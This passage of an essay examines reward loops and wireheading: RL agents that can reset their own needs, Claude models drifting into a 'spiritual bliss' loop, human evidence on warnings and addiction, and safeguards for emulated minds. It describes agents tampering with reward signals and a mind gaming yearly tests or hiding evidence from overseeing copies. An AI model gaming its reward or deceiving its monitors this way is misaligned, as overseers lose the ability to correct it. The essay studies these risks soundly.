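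The agents learned to solve the task in 2 of 80 training runs with this action and in 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, which also involved a key and a locked door, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

An agent can earn at most 0.75 per episode from resetting its needs. Each need starts at 0.5, and the agent's total "drive" is the sum of their squares, or 0.75. The reward at each step is the amount by which the drive falls, so the rewards over an episode add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, however often the agent presses. Reaching the goal brings a further reward. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the first task and found that on every one an agent could earn at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and then solving the task. The trained agents earned about 0.7.

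Unlike Olds's rats, these agents didn't press frantically. Their behaviour stayed close to random, and in some settings they pressed less often than chance. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent of episodes. Metoyer concludes that they failed to learn the task, not that they learned to tamper.

It isn't entirely clear why the agents that could reset their needs failed. Relieving a need normally rewards an agent for useful steps such as opening the door, but an agent that has just reset its needs gets almost no reward for these steps. This can't be the whole explanation, because under the same training settings, agents with no needs at all solved the first task in 11 of 20 runs, while agents that could reset their needs solved it in 1 of 20.

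With a penalty of 0.01 for each press, the agents solved the task in 3 of 20 runs. With a penalty of 0.1 they solved it in all 20, although Metoyer had predicted that they would go on tampering. At 0.1, an agent that can solve the task has no reason to press. For a smaller grid where the agent does not need to explore, Metoyer calculated that the best strategy stops pressing once the penalty is above about 0.011, because pressing adds very little to the reward from solving the task. Frequent pressing is a net loss in any case, since the needs grow back slowly and an agent must wait about 29 steps after a reset before another press relieves 0.1 of drive.

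Some agents without the reset action got into a different loop, repeatedly picking up the key and dropping it. In the first task, 18 of 20 runs ended this way when the needs grew quickly, and none did when they grew slowly. These agents kept one need low while the other two rose nearly to their maximum, so their total reward was negative. Metoyer tried starting agents in the room with the goal early in training, to help them find the better reward sooner. This didn't help, since 10 of 20 still ended up in the loop, compared with 9 of 20 without the head start. In the second task, agents also repeated the pick-up at first, but nearly all stopped.

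This shows a limit of the theorems, which describe agents that always find the best option. A mind that learns by trial and error can settle into a loop that gives it less reward than it could get otherwise, because it never learns to do anything better. Metoyer's agents couldn't be told about the door, but a person or an emulation could be, and information might greatly help a mind that is stuck for this reason.

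Repetition can also occur without any reward. In 2025 Anthropic reported that pairs of its Claude models, left to talk to each other, often drifted into repetitive exchanges on spiritual themes, which it called a "spiritual bliss" state. Each model continues the text in front of it, so a warm and mystical message probably makes a similar reply more likely. The models receive no reward during such a conversation, so they have no signal to tamper with, and the behavior is neither wireheading nor strictly a reward loop. The name describes the tone of the messages, and we can't tell from the messages alone whether either model felt blissful.

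## What warnings achieve in people

An idealised agent with the right goals can avoid a trap just by foreseeing it, because it always acts on its own conclusions, but people often fail to act on theirs. Someone can believe that a third drink will spoil tomorrow, want tomorrow to go well, and still order it.

A warning can change what a person believes about the consequences of an action, whether they try it, and what they do after trying it. It can easily change the beliefs without changing the behaviour.

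### Drug lessons, cigarette packets and gambling messages

DARE, an American programme in which police officers taught schoolchildren about drugs, is a well-studied example. In 1994 Ennett and colleagues combined eight evaluations of it. The average pupil who took the course did better than about 66 per cent of pupils who didn't on knowledge of drugs, but better than only about 52 per cent on avoiding drug use, where 50 would mean no effect. In 2004 West and O'Neal combined eleven studies and found an effect on drug use even closer to zero.

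Warnings on cigarette packets reach people who already smoke. In a trial published in 2016, Brewer and colleagues put either pictures of the harm done by smoking or a short text warning on the packets of 2,149 American smokers for four weeks. In the picture group 40 per cent tried to quit, compared with 34 per cent in the text group. By the end, 5.7 per cent of the picture group had gone at least a week without smoking, compared with 3.8 per cent of the text group. The pictures helped about two more smokers in a hundred to stop for at least a week, which is a large benefit across a country with millions of smokers but gives each smoker little protection. In a smaller trial from 2021, Strong and colleagues gave Californian smokers packets with graphic warnings for three months, which changed how they thought about cigarettes but not how much they smoked.

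Gambling messages have done no better. British gambling advertisements long carried the slogan "When the fun stops, stop". In an experiment published in 2022, Newall and colleagues tested the slogan on people betting real money at online roulette and found no evidence that it reduced betting.

These warnings are weak because gamblers learn almost nothing new from a slogan and most smokers have known for years that smoking kills. A better test would use people who know far more about a drug than they could learn from any leaflet.

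### The doctors who know the drugs

Anaesthetists come close to this, because they give patients powerful opioids and sedatives every day, know what the drugs do, and can easily take some themselves.

Warner, Berge and colleagues (2013), in *Substance Use Disorder Among Anesthesiology Residents, 1975–2009*, searched the training and death records of 44,612 American doctors who had begun training in anaesthesia. They found evidence that 384, or 0.86 per cent, had a drug or alcohol disorder during training. Where the records named the substance, 57 per cent had used intravenous opioids. Half of those with a known date of first use had started at least two and a half years into their training, so ignorance of the drugs is unlikely to explain their use.

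Twenty-eight of the 384 died during training, all from causes related to drugs or alcohol. Among those who survived and whose problem was discovered, Warner and colleagues estimate that 43 per cent would relapse at least once within 30 years. Ninety-one had already relapsed, and for twelve of them death was the first sign of it. These people had a doctor's knowledge of the drug, their own experience of addiction and a career to lose.

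The risk continues after training. *Substance Use Disorder in Physicians after Completion of Training* (2020) covered 44,736 anaesthetists who had finished training with no known substance use disorder, and estimated that 1.6 per cent would develop one within 30 years. Of the 601 who had developed one, 19 per cent had died of it. Both sets of figures are probably too low, because they include only cases that reached a certifying board or ended in death.

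One could also read these numbers as good news, since about 99 per cent of trainees had no recorded disorder despite having the drugs at hand. It is hard to say how much of this is due to knowledge, because there are no anaesthetists ignorant of what opioids do to compare them with. The nearest comparison is with the public. *Substance Misuse Among Medical Students, Resident Physicians, and Fellow Physicians* reports that, in research begun in the 1990s, medical students and young doctors used less tobacco, cannabis and cocaine than other people, but at least as much alcohol and as many benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. Perhaps their knowledge deters them from using some drugs, but not those that are legal or easy for them to get. Access matters for the anaesthetic propofol. *Fatal Administration of Propofol* found that 23 of 30 people known to have died from it by accident were medical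 workers who used it habitually.

Teaching hospitals have also tried more warnings. According to HealthLeaders, several widely reported deaths in the 1990s led to efforts to educate trainees and their spouses, and cases then seemed to fall. Warner and colleagues found lower rates from about 1996 to 2002, but the highest rates in their study came after 2003. Any benefit from the education wore off within about a decade, and there may have been none, since hospitals were tightening their control of drugs at the same time and the number of trainees had dropped. In a survey of 123 anaesthesia departments, reported by Duke Health, 47 per cent had increased their teaching about drug abuse and 63 per cent had tightened their drug-handling procedures, yet abuse rates seemed to have changed little.

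How much a warning could help someone already addicted depends partly on what addiction is. *Addiction between compulsion and choice* (Holton and Berridge, 2014) describes two camps. One thinks a brain disease takes away addicts' control of what they do, and the other thinks addicts choose as everyone does, based on beliefs and desires. If the first camp were right, a warning after exposure would be useless. The relapses of well-informed doctors fit that view. But *Five year outcomes in a cohort study of physicians* (McLellan, Skipper and colleagues, 2008) followed addicted doctors through monitoring programmes and found that most were working five years later, which suggests that they still had some control.

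### Knowing that you will give in

A person can believe a warning completely and still act against it because of present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to whatever happens now. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin have compared naive present-biased people, who expect to stick to their plans, with sophisticated ones, who correctly foresee that they won't.

Suppose that resisting a temptation takes 1 unit of effort today and 6 tomorrow, and brings a benefit of 10 units later, but only to a person who resists on both days. Suppose also that the person counts anything that isn't immediate at half its value. Today, the plan to resist twice looks worthwhile, because it is worth −1 − 3 + 5 = 1. But tomorrow the effort of 6 will be immediate and count in full, while the benefit will still count as 5, so the person will give in.

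The naive agent doesn't foresee that it will give in tomorrow, so it resists today and gives up 1 for no benefit. The sophisticated agent does foresee this, so it gives in today. But it would give up as much as 1 today for an arrangement that forced it to resist tomorrow, because the plan is worth 1 to it.

| Agent | Today | Tomorrow | Total, with every day counted in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Resists | Gives in | −1 |
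| Sophisticated, unable to bind itself | Gives in | Gives in | 0 |
| Sophisticated, able to bind itself | Resists | Resists | 3, minus the price of binding |

Here an agent that foresees giving in but cannot bind itself gives in earlier, though it at least saves some effort. This awareness becomes harmful if one day's resistance also brings a health benefit of 1.5 later, whatever happens tomorrow. The naive agent still resists today and ends up 0.5 ahead. The sophisticated agent counts the benefit as only 0.75, less than the effort of 1, and gives in at once as before. It would have been better off believing that it would resist on both days.

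Over a long wait, awareness can do much more damage. Suppose a bottle of wine gets 10 per cent better every year and its owner must drink it within a hundred years. The owner has a mild present bias and values any future pleasure at nine-tenths of the same pleasure now. In year 99, next year's wine would be 1.1 times as good, but 1.1 × 0.9 is only 0.99, so the owner drinks it now. A sophisticated owner foresees this in year 98, faces the same choice between this year's wine and next year's, and drinks it then. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the sophisticated owner opens the bottle in the first year. A naive owner always expects to wait until the end, and so holds out until year 99, when the wine is more than 11,000 times as good as it was at the start. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin call the sophisticated owner's backward reasoning "unwinding". They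 show that when the pleasure is immediate, even a tiny present bias can severely harm sophisticated people, whereas naive people lose little.

Addiction is more complicated because using a drug now makes it harder to refuse later. In *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002) describe two opposite effects of being aware of one's future self-control problems. Sophisticated people, who have this awareness, may start using because they expect to end up addicted anyway, or they may refuse because they see that a first use would lead to many more. If the temptation never fades, sophisticated people who have never used the drug are more likely than naive ones to become addicted, but sophisticated addicts are more likely to quit than naive addicts, who keep planning to quit soon.

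In one of their examples, the temptation does fade. The first use, in youth, is worth 8, and each later use is worth only 1. Someone who used the drug in the previous period feels 3 worse if they use it again and 12 worse if they stop. Because of present bias and some ordinary discounting, the next period counts 0.45 times as much as this one. A naive young person expects to use the drug once and then quit. The loss of 12 from quitting counts as only 5.4 today, less than the pleasure of 8, so they start. Next period, they would lose 12 immediately by quitting, but only a net 2 by using the drug again and quitting later. They put off quitting then, and in every period afterwards. A sophisticated young person sees that a first use would lead to losing 2 per period for life. Even after discounting, that loss counts as 9, more than the pleasure of 8, so they never start.

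O'Donoghue and Rabin think this second case is more realistic, because a drug seldom appeals as much at sixty as at twenty. They conclude that present bias is a plausible cause of severely harmful addiction only in people who are at least partly unaware of it. Warning people about their own bias should therefore usually help. But a mind that doesn't age might find an electrode as tempting in its five-thousandth year as in its fiftieth, and then the case they consider unrealistic would apply.

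Their formulas also show that, in that case, a longer life greatly widens the gap between knowing about one's weakness and being able to bind oneself. They assume that present bias makes people count the future at 0.8 of its value, and that each year counts 0.95 as much as the year before, partly because people may die. A sophisticated person, who knows about this bias, can then lose up to 3.8 times the lasting harm done by one year's use if they think addiction is inevitable. Someone with the same bias who could bind themselves at the start would lose at most 0.23 times that harm. If each year counts 0.999 as much as the last, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about a thousand years, the two figures become roughly 200 and 0.25.

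Most people are probably somewhere between naive and sophisticated. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2001), in *Risky Behavior among Youths*, describe partially naive people, who know they have a weakness but underestimate it. In the two-day example, an agent will give something up to bind itself only if it expects to count the future at less than 0.6 tomorrow, because 10 later would then seem worth less than 6 now. A warning that lowered its estimate from 1 to 0.7 would make the estimate more realistic but wouldn't change the agent's behavior.

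Present bias may also weaken with age. O'Donoghue and Rabin use a small study of choices between money now and money later to estimate how steeply people discount the first year of a delay. They estimate rates of 111 per cent for twelve-year-olds, 60 per cent for twenty-year-olds and 14 per cent for people averaging sixty-eight. They are very sceptical of the exact numbers, and money means different things to a child and a pensioner. Still, if the trend is real, binding might matter most in the early centuries of a long life.

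### Why a calm person misjudges craving

Real people apparently don't know exactly how strong tomorrow's temptation will be, even when they have felt it many times, whereas O'Donoghue and Rabin's naive and sophisticated agents both do.

*Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) describes a study by George Loewenstein and colleagues of 13 heroin addicts taking buprenorphine, a heroin substitute. The participants made real choices between money and an extra dose, either of which they would receive in five days, when their next regular dose would be overdue. They valued the extra dose at a median of $60 just before a dose, while they were craving, but at $35 just after one. Both rewards came on the same day, so impatience can't explain the difference. When craving participants could have the extra dose immediately, they valued it at $75.

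O'Donoghue and Rabin call such mistakes projection bias and describe a simple model of them. In this model, people's prediction of how much they will value something is a weighted average of how much they will actually value it and how much they value it in their present state. If the dose is really worth $75 to someone craving the drug, and a satisfied person would pay nothing for another dose right away, a prediction of $35 gives the present state a weight of about 53 per cent. If a satisfied person would pay something, the weight is higher. So these experienced users seem to have given at least as much weight to how they felt at the moment as to how they would feel in five days.

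Thirteen people is a very small sample. *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* describes a similar buprenorphine study in which another 13 people dropped out, so those who remained may not be typical. Two other findings fit the result, however. According to *A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving*, methadone patients offered more money for drug-related items when their craving was stronger, though they weren't asked to predict this. In a study described in the University of Pittsburgh's *Trouble Quitting?*, smokers predicted how much money they would need to put off smoking at a later session. Nearly half of those who weren't craving a cigarette at the time later asked for more than they had predicted, compared with a quarter of those who were.

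Young smokers make a similar mistake when predicting years ahead rather than days. Of American high-school students who smoked less than one cigarette a day, 15 per cent thought they might still be smoking in five years, but 43 per cent were. They may have been wrong for many reasons besides misjudging their cravings.

If experienced users misjudge craving, people who have never felt it are unlikely to judge it better. UAMS, the medical university that announced the buprenorphine results, suggests that such people may "tempt fate" by experimenting because they expect quitting to be easy. Someone considering an electrode would have even less relevant experience, since no drug they had tried would have acted so directly on wanting.

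### Experiences nobody can judge in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a more fundamental doubt about foresight in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Paul argues that some experiences teach a person something they couldn't have learned any other way, and also change what the person cares about. Having a child may be one. Paul also imagines an offer to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted, and they say it is wonderful but that you can't understand it while you are human. You can't work out how much you would value being a vampire, because you don't know what it is like and would judge it afterwards by a vampire's standards.

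A pleasure electrode seems to fit this description very well. People who haven't used one can't properly imagine it, and it might change its user's values within minutes. Users' reports are also of limited help, because a user in real bliss would urge others to use one, but so might a user driven by wanting who felt no pleasure at all.

People can refuse something without knowing what it is like. American government surveys suggest that only about 2 per cent of people aged twelve or over have ever tried heroin. Most of the rest don't know how it feels or how strong the craving would be, but they have heard that it ruins lives and they leave it alone.

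This reply works because a person can judge some consequences without having the experience. They can see that addicts lose their jobs and die young, and they already know they don't want that. Paul's problem is serious only when the result looks neutral or good from the outside, as it does with the vampires. It would be very serious for a device that left its users healthy, polite and in bliss.

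The same example limits what the buprenorphine study shows. Someone who refuses ever to try heroin doesn't need to know whether the craving is worth $35 or $75. Underestimating the craving is dangerous mainly to someone who is considering trying heroin once or has already tried it. If the pull of a reward is weak until the first try, a simple rule against trying it may protect people better than an accurate description of the craving.

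Warnings alone do not explain the 98 per cent. Heroin is illegal and hard to find in many places, and most people have no friends who use it. Anaesthetists, who lack some of these protections, do take opioids in small but steady numbers. Still, beliefs about danger seem to have some influence. O'Donoghue and Rabin cite research in which young people used less cannabis when they thought it more harmful, and in which twelve- and thirteen-year-olds' opinions of its effects predicted whether they used it a year later. These are correlations, so children who were never going to use the drug may have found it easier to believe it was harmful.

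Young people generally don't think they are safe, either. In a survey that O'Donoghue and Rabin describe, American fifteen- and sixteen-year-olds on average put their chance of dying in the next year at 18.6 per cent, when the real figure was about 0.08 per cent. Frightening them further probably wouldn't achieve much, which may be one reason courses like DARE add so little to what children have already heard.

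### A warning after ten thousand years

Nobody has tested a warning over more than a few decades, but we can calculate how much one would help if it faded. Suppose a mind has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of falling into a reward loop, and a warning cuts this by 90 per cent at first but loses half its effect every ten years. Over fifty years, the warning lowers the total risk from about 4.9 to 3.7 per cent. Over ten thousand years it makes almost no difference, because it wears off so early. Even if someone renewed the warning often enough to keep it at full strength, the risk over ten thousand years would be 63 per cent.

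An emulation could store the words of a warning perfectly but might still forget how strong a craving had felt. Carnegie Mellon University, which took part in the smoking study, says people predict poorly partly because they fail to remember how intense their past cravings were. A mind might read in its diary that it had once spent a terrible decade on a device and feel nothing. An emulation might one day be able to replay the craving as a reminder, though that would risk bringing back the wish to satisfy it.

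Changing values would weaken even a warning that the mind remembered vividly. "You will neglect your children" is a powerful warning to a parent, but it means little to someone whose children have been independent for nine thousand years. A warning about unfinished work fails once the work is finished or the mind has lost interest in it, even if every fact in the warning is still true and the mind agrees with all of them.

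The warning might also describe the wrong danger. Someone who had learned to avoid wires in the brain might not recognise the risk in a painkiller, a game or a small adjustment to their mood. A broader warning against every new source of pleasure would cover these, but it would usually be a false alarm. If each new device had a 1 per cent chance of trapping its user, about 60 per cent of minds could try fifty of them without harm. They would have good reason to think the warning exaggerated, and the minds whose experience could correct them would still be trapped.

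## Commitment devices and how well they hold

Someone who expects to ignore a warning later can act on it now, by making the later choice impossible, slower or more expensive. Economists call this a commitment device. For example, a smoker might give their cigarettes to a friend before a party.

O'Donoghue and Rabin calculated that agents who could bind themselves would do far better than agents who only knew their own weakness, but they assumed the binding would hold. Real commitments often fail, as when Portenoy's patient had other people limit her access to her stimulator, then took it back after a short break.

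Commitment devices work in different ways, so they also fail in different ways.

| Method | Example | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Removing access | A casino agrees to turn a gambler away | The gambler finds another casino |
| Adding a price | A smoker loses a deposit if they smoke | The craving is stronger than the fear of losing the money |
| Adding a delay | A phone unlocks an app only after 20 minutes | The craving outlasts the wait |
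| Giving someone else the key | A doctor controls the current in a brain implant | The doctor gives in, or the patient finds another doctor |
| Blocking the reward | An injection stops heroin from producing a high | The person skips the next injection |
| Weakening the wish | A drug reduces the craving for alcohol | The craving returns when the treatment ends |

### Locks and delays

Casino self-exclusion works by removing access. A gambler asks a casino to refuse them entry for a fixed period, and in many schemes they can't cancel the request early. Britain's GAMSTOP does the same for all licensed gambling websites. The gambler's resolve on a particular night then matters much less, because staff or software block them. But staff don't always recognise an excluded gambler, who can also look for a casino or website outside the scheme. Removing access works best when a reward has only one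 source. It would be easier to keep someone away from an electrode that only one hospital could implant than from gambling.

A delay is gentler, and it can work even if it changes only the timing. Suppose an agent counts anything in the future at half its value. It will accept a pleasure worth 6 now that causes a harm of 10 later, because 6 − 5 = 1. If it has to order the pleasure a day ahead, it halves both values and refuses, because 3 − 5 = −2.

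*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes an experiment with about 2,000 American adults that used both locks and delays. In 2020 the participants installed an app that measured their time on social media, YouTube and web browsers. Some could also set a daily limit for each app, starting the next day. When they reached an app's limit, the phone blocked that app. Depending on their group, they could override the block immediately, after 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not at all.

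Setting a limit was optional, but 89 per cent of the people who could set one did. Over twelve weeks, people with access to the limits used the apps for 22 minutes a day less than the control group, a reduction of about 16 per cent that showed no sign of fading. Allcott and colleagues estimate that poor self-control accounted for 48 minutes of daily use, so the limits removed a little less than half of that excess. They say the effect would probably have been smaller without their survey, which guided people through choosing limits that matched how much they wanted to use the apps.

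### Money at stake

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested a commitment device for smokers in the Philippines. Bank staff approached people in the street and offered 781 smokers a savings account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. Customers who then passed a urine test for nicotine got all their money back. If a customer failed or missed the test, the bank gave the savings to charity. The average customer ended up risking about 550 pesos (US$11), roughly a fifth of a month's income.

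Only 83 people, or 11 per cent, signed up, and about two thirds of the people who opened accounts lost their money. Even so, the offer seems to have helped people quit. A year later, when nobody had money at stake, the bank gave surprise tests to everyone it could find. People who had been offered the contract were 3 to 6 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group. Only about 9 to 15 per cent of the control group had quit.

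It is less clear that the contract itself caused the difference. In the largest of the three rounds of recruitment, 24 per cent of the signers who took the surprise test passed it, compared with 18 per cent of the people who had turned the contract down and 14 per cent of the control group. As a group, the people offered the contract beat the control group by 5 percentage points, but there were so few signers that their better results explain only about 1 of those points. Giné and colleagues suggest that the offer alone may have encouraged some people to quit, though the difference could also be partly luck. Many signers also had a weekly visit from someone who collected their deposits, and J-PAL, a research network that runs experiments on poverty, points out that nobody knows how much these visits contributed.

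Another group of smokers were offered a wallet-sized warning picture instead, such as one of a blackened lung. More than 99 per cent accepted one, but a year later only 6 per cent said they were using it to help them avoid smoking, and the pictures had little effect on how many quit.

A penalty also has to be large enough, as Metoyer found with the penalty for resetting an artificial agent's needs. Losing a month's income would hardly deter a mind that had saved for a thousand years. Some minds might accept almost any penalty, just as most of Harada and colleagues' mice accepted electric shocks to keep getting their laser.

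### Doctors under supervision

Addicted doctors in the United States can face a much harsher penalty, the loss of their career. McLellan and colleagues studied 904 of them in 16 state programmes, which usually required treatment followed by five years of monitoring. The doctors had to phone every working day to find out whether they had been picked for a drug test. Staff watched them produce about three quarters of the urine samples, and monitors visited their workplaces unannounced. Doctors who relapsed seriously or refused to cooperate could lose their licence.

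Of the 647 doctors who completed their monitoring or had it extended, 19 per cent tested positive at least once over an average of 56 months. In the general population, 40 to 60 per cent of people relapse within six months of finishing treatment. The 19 per cent excludes 155 doctors who didn't complete the programme, but even if all of them had relapsed, about 65 per cent of the 802 doctors with known outcomes would have had no detected relapse. However, the study had no control group, and doctors usually have more money and better jobs to return to than other people in treatment.

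Olufemi, Merlo and colleagues (2025) reported less impressive results in *Monitoring outcomes of substance use disorder among healthcare professionals in Utah*, a later study of 183 health workers, most of them nurses. Nearly half used drugs or alcohol again while under supervision, most often in the first year. Yet of the 102 people with five years of records, 81 per cent completed the programme. This kind of supervision may therefore do more to stop a lapse from becoming permanent than to prevent one. That could be enough for a mind with thousands of years to live, because a loop that someone notices and interrupts within a few months is not a trapping state.

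The monitoring works only on people who stay within its reach. Twenty-four of the doctors in McLellan and colleagues' study moved away without telling their programme, apparently to escape the monitoring.

### The patient who wanted to be a little happier

A monitor who can punish a doctor for taking a drug doesn't control the supply, but with a brain implant, another person can control the reward directly. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a central part of the reward system, and the stimulation relieved his symptoms fairly well. A few years later, he went to a hospital in Tübingen to have the battery changed. The neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety from 1 to 10.

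| Voltage | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | About normal | About normal |
| 4 | 10 | None |
| 5 | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts, the man smiled broadly and said it was like being high on drugs. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts, which left him feeling roughly normal and wouldn't drain the expensive battery too quickly.

The next day, before going home, he asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up. He said he felt fine but needed to be "a little happier" in the weeks ahead. Synofzik refused, telling him that permanent rapture might not be healthy and that people should leave room for their moods to rise and fall. The man eventually accepted this and agreed to come back for regular checkups, but he soon stopped coming and the hospital lost track of him.

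Nobody knows whether the man later found a doctor who would give him 4 volts. His request isn't clear evidence of addiction, since anyone who had felt wonderful one day might ask for a little more of it the next. The refusal held at first because, unlike Portenoy's patient, he couldn't adjust the stimulation himself. But Synofzik could refuse only as long as the man kept coming to him, and any other doctor with the right equipment could have changed the setting.

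The man hadn't asked Synofzik for this restriction, so it wasn't a commitment device. The difference matters because whoever controls the device may have purposes of their own. Schermer (2011), in *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, discusses a young woman whose implant at first did nothing for her compulsions but suddenly made her very happy. She asked her psychiatrist, Damiaan Denys, to leave the settings alone. He switched the device off because he thought his job was to treat her complaints, not to make her happy. Anyone who gives someone else control of their reward system should therefore make sure that person knows the purpose of the arrangement.

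### Blocking the reward or weakening the wish

Naltrexone blocks the brain receptors that opioids act on. After a long-acting injection, a person who takes heroin feels little or no high for about a month, and can't undo the injection if they change their mind the next day. But they must stop using opioids for a week or more before the first injection, because otherwise naltrexone brings on sudden withdrawal. They can also refuse the next injection and wait for the last one to wear off.

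Naltrexone also helps some heavy drinkers, though not much. *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which people given the long-acting form had about 1.2 fewer heavy drinking days a month than people given a placebo.

Their own trial tested semaglutide, a diabetes and obesity drug that imitates the gut hormone GLP-1. For 26 weeks, 108 people with obesity and a drinking problem received weekly injections of either semaglutide or a salt-water placebo, and all were offered therapy. At the start, they were drinking heavily on about 17 days in 30. By the end, the semaglutide group had about four fewer heavy drinking days a month than the placebo group, after adjusting for differences at the start. Their craving also fell by 9 points on a 30-point scale, versus 6 in the placebo group.

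If semaglutide works by reducing craving, it removes the desire that a person would otherwise have to resist, which locks and prices can't do. But it might reduce drinking by causing nausea, which 57 per cent of the semaglutide group had at some point, compared with 7 per cent of the placebo group. Klausen and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely because the nausea mostly passed. Singh and Das (2026), in *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, think that nausea, weight loss and feeling full sooner deserve as much consideration as a direct effect on the brain's reward system.

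Other trials have not settled the question. An earlier trial of a similar drug, exenatide, found no overall reduction in heavy drinking, although the drug weakened the brain's response to pictures and other reminders of alcohol. CU Anschutz's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?* (2026) reports that semaglutide pills reduced heavy drinking days in an eight-week trial of 50 adults. According to Singh and Das, the pills also reduced craving in daily life, but the reduction was not significant when experimenters tried to provoke craving in the laboratory.

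No trial has shown that the benefit lasts after people stop taking the drug. *GLP-1–targeted therapies for alcohol and other substance use disorders* points out that appetite may return strongly when people stop taking these drugs for weight loss, and that the same might happen with alcohol. Someone who relied on a weekly injection for a thousand years would need about 52,000 injections. If they had a one-in-a-thousand chance each week of stopping treatment for good, they would have an even chance of stopping within about 13 years.

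An emulation could perhaps remove a craving permanently with a single edit, but it would have to identify the craving in advance and remove nothing else. An edit that reduced wanting in general might also take away the emulation's interest in its friends and work.

### How many people bind themselves

Most people offered a strongly binding device turn it down. In the Philippine experiment, 11 per cent of the smokers who were offered a contract signed it. Although 73 per cent wanted to stop smoking at some time in their lives, only 18 per cent wanted to stop right away. When no collector came to pick up the deposits, only 4 per cent signed.

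Most of the doctors in McLellan and colleagues' study had little choice about entering monitoring. Licensing boards, hospitals or other bodies had formally ordered 55 per cent of them to do so, and families, colleagues or employers had put pressure on the rest. Of the 515 who completed their contracts and were free to leave, 67 (13 per cent) chose to continue being monitored, usually as a precaution against relapse.

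Drugs that help people drink less aren't popular either. Only 2 of the 108 people in Klausen and colleagues' trial had ever tried naltrexone, though the trial excluded anyone already taking a drug for their drinking. In NIH's *Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking* (2026), the head of the US government's alcohol research institute calls the approved drugs "vastly underutilized".

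People are more willing to accept mild restrictions. Phone limits are popular, and Giné and colleagues mention an experiment in which 37 of 51 business students chose to set themselves binding coursework deadlines. Missing a deadline or losing Instagram for an evening is much less serious than losing a fifth of a month's income.

The smokers may have had good reason to be cautious, since most of those who signed lost their money. But some people also don't realise they need a device. In *Digital Addiction*, the original report of the phone experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) conclude that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems. Such people will tend to choose a device that is too weak, or none at all. The smokers who signed were more likely than the others to say they already avoided places that made them want to smoke, so the contract may have attracted people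 who were already fairly good at managing themselves.

A long life would provide more chances to accept a permanent safeguard. If 11 per cent of the minds without one accepted it each time they heard about it, once a century, about 90 per cent would have it after two thousand years. That assumes each decision is independent of the last, which is too optimistic, because many of the minds that refuse once would refuse every time.

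### Safeguards for digital minds

Nobody has made an emulation yet, so all the safeguards in this table are either proposals or fiction.

| Safeguard | Status | Who holds the key | Can the trapped mind revoke it? | Does it outlast the temptation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that forces a change of activity | Fiction | The program | Yes, if it can edit the program | Yes, while the program keeps running |
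| Saved copies to restore from | Proposal | Whoever stores the copies | Yes, if it can delete them or forbid their use | Only while someone is willing to restore them |
| A trusted copy with power to intervene | Proposal | An earlier version of the mind | Not directly, but it may deceive or persuade the copy | Yes, if the copy and its powers survive |
| A waiting period before self-modification | Proposal | The software that makes the edits | Not if it applies to its own removal | Only if the temptation fades during the wait |

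The supervising program is Egan's exoself, which gives Peer a new vocation at random intervals. Its advantage is that it doesn't have to recognise a loop. If a tenth of the vocations on its list were as empty as carving table legs, and all lasted equally long on average, Peer would spend about a tenth of his life on empty ones but would never be stuck in any of them. It would also interrupt him halfway through a mathematical discovery, because it doesn't distinguish valuable vocations from empty ones. And it protects him only if he can't switch it off while he is obsessed with table legs. A mind that can edit its own desires can probably edit a program running beside it, unless the program runs on a computer that the mind can't reach.

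Someone has to decide when to use a saved copy. Friends could do this, but over thousands of years they may die, lose interest or fall into loops themselves. The mind could instead arrange to be restored automatically if it failed a yearly test, such as holding a sensible conversation about something other than its device. But a clever wirehead might leave the device for an hour, pass the test and go straight back. The Philippine smokers had a similar loophole, because they knew the date of their six-month test and could pass it by not smoking for a few days beforehand. Surprise tests would be harder to cheat.

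The age of the restored copy also matters. Restoring last week's copy erases only a week of the mind's life, but that copy may already have been planning to use the device. A copy from a century ago is less likely to have been planning this, but restoring it erases a hundred years.

A trusted copy of the mind, rather than friends, could make these decisions. In the closest published proposal, by Finnveden and colleagues, an early version of a mind can raise the alarm. For a single long-lived mind, the copy could sleep for a century, wake for a day, examine its later self and intervene if necessary. Someone would then reset the copy to its original state so that its values never drifted. The copy would have to do the examination without trying the device, because it has the same tastes as its later self and might like the device just as much.

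The copy could also make mistakes, particularly about a later self that had changed for good reasons. Suppose it wrongly intervenes in 1 per cent of its checks. Over a hundred checks, the chance of at least one wrongful intervention is 63 per cent. If two out of three independent judges with the same error rate had to agree, the chance would fall to about 3 per cent. But three identical copies that heard the same evidence would make the same mistakes, so at least some of the judges should be other people. The later self must not control the evidence, because it could hide signs of wireheading from the judges.

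A waiting period would be the easiest of these to build. The mind could request any edit to its desires, but the software would make the change only after a year, and the mind could cancel at any time before then. A mind with present bias judges the edit more fairly when none of the pleasure is immediate, just as it does when ordering a pleasure a day ahead. There should be no final confirmation at the end of the year, since this would bring back an immediate temptation. The delay wouldn't stop a hedonistic agent that wanted the edit for its own sake, because it would wait out the year.

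The one-year wait would also be safer if it required both a calendar year and a year of the mind's own experience. With only a calendar year, the mind could pause itself and wake up when the wait was over, without having spent any time thinking. With only a year of experience, a mind running a thousand times faster than its friends would finish in about nine hours, before most of them had heard about the plan.

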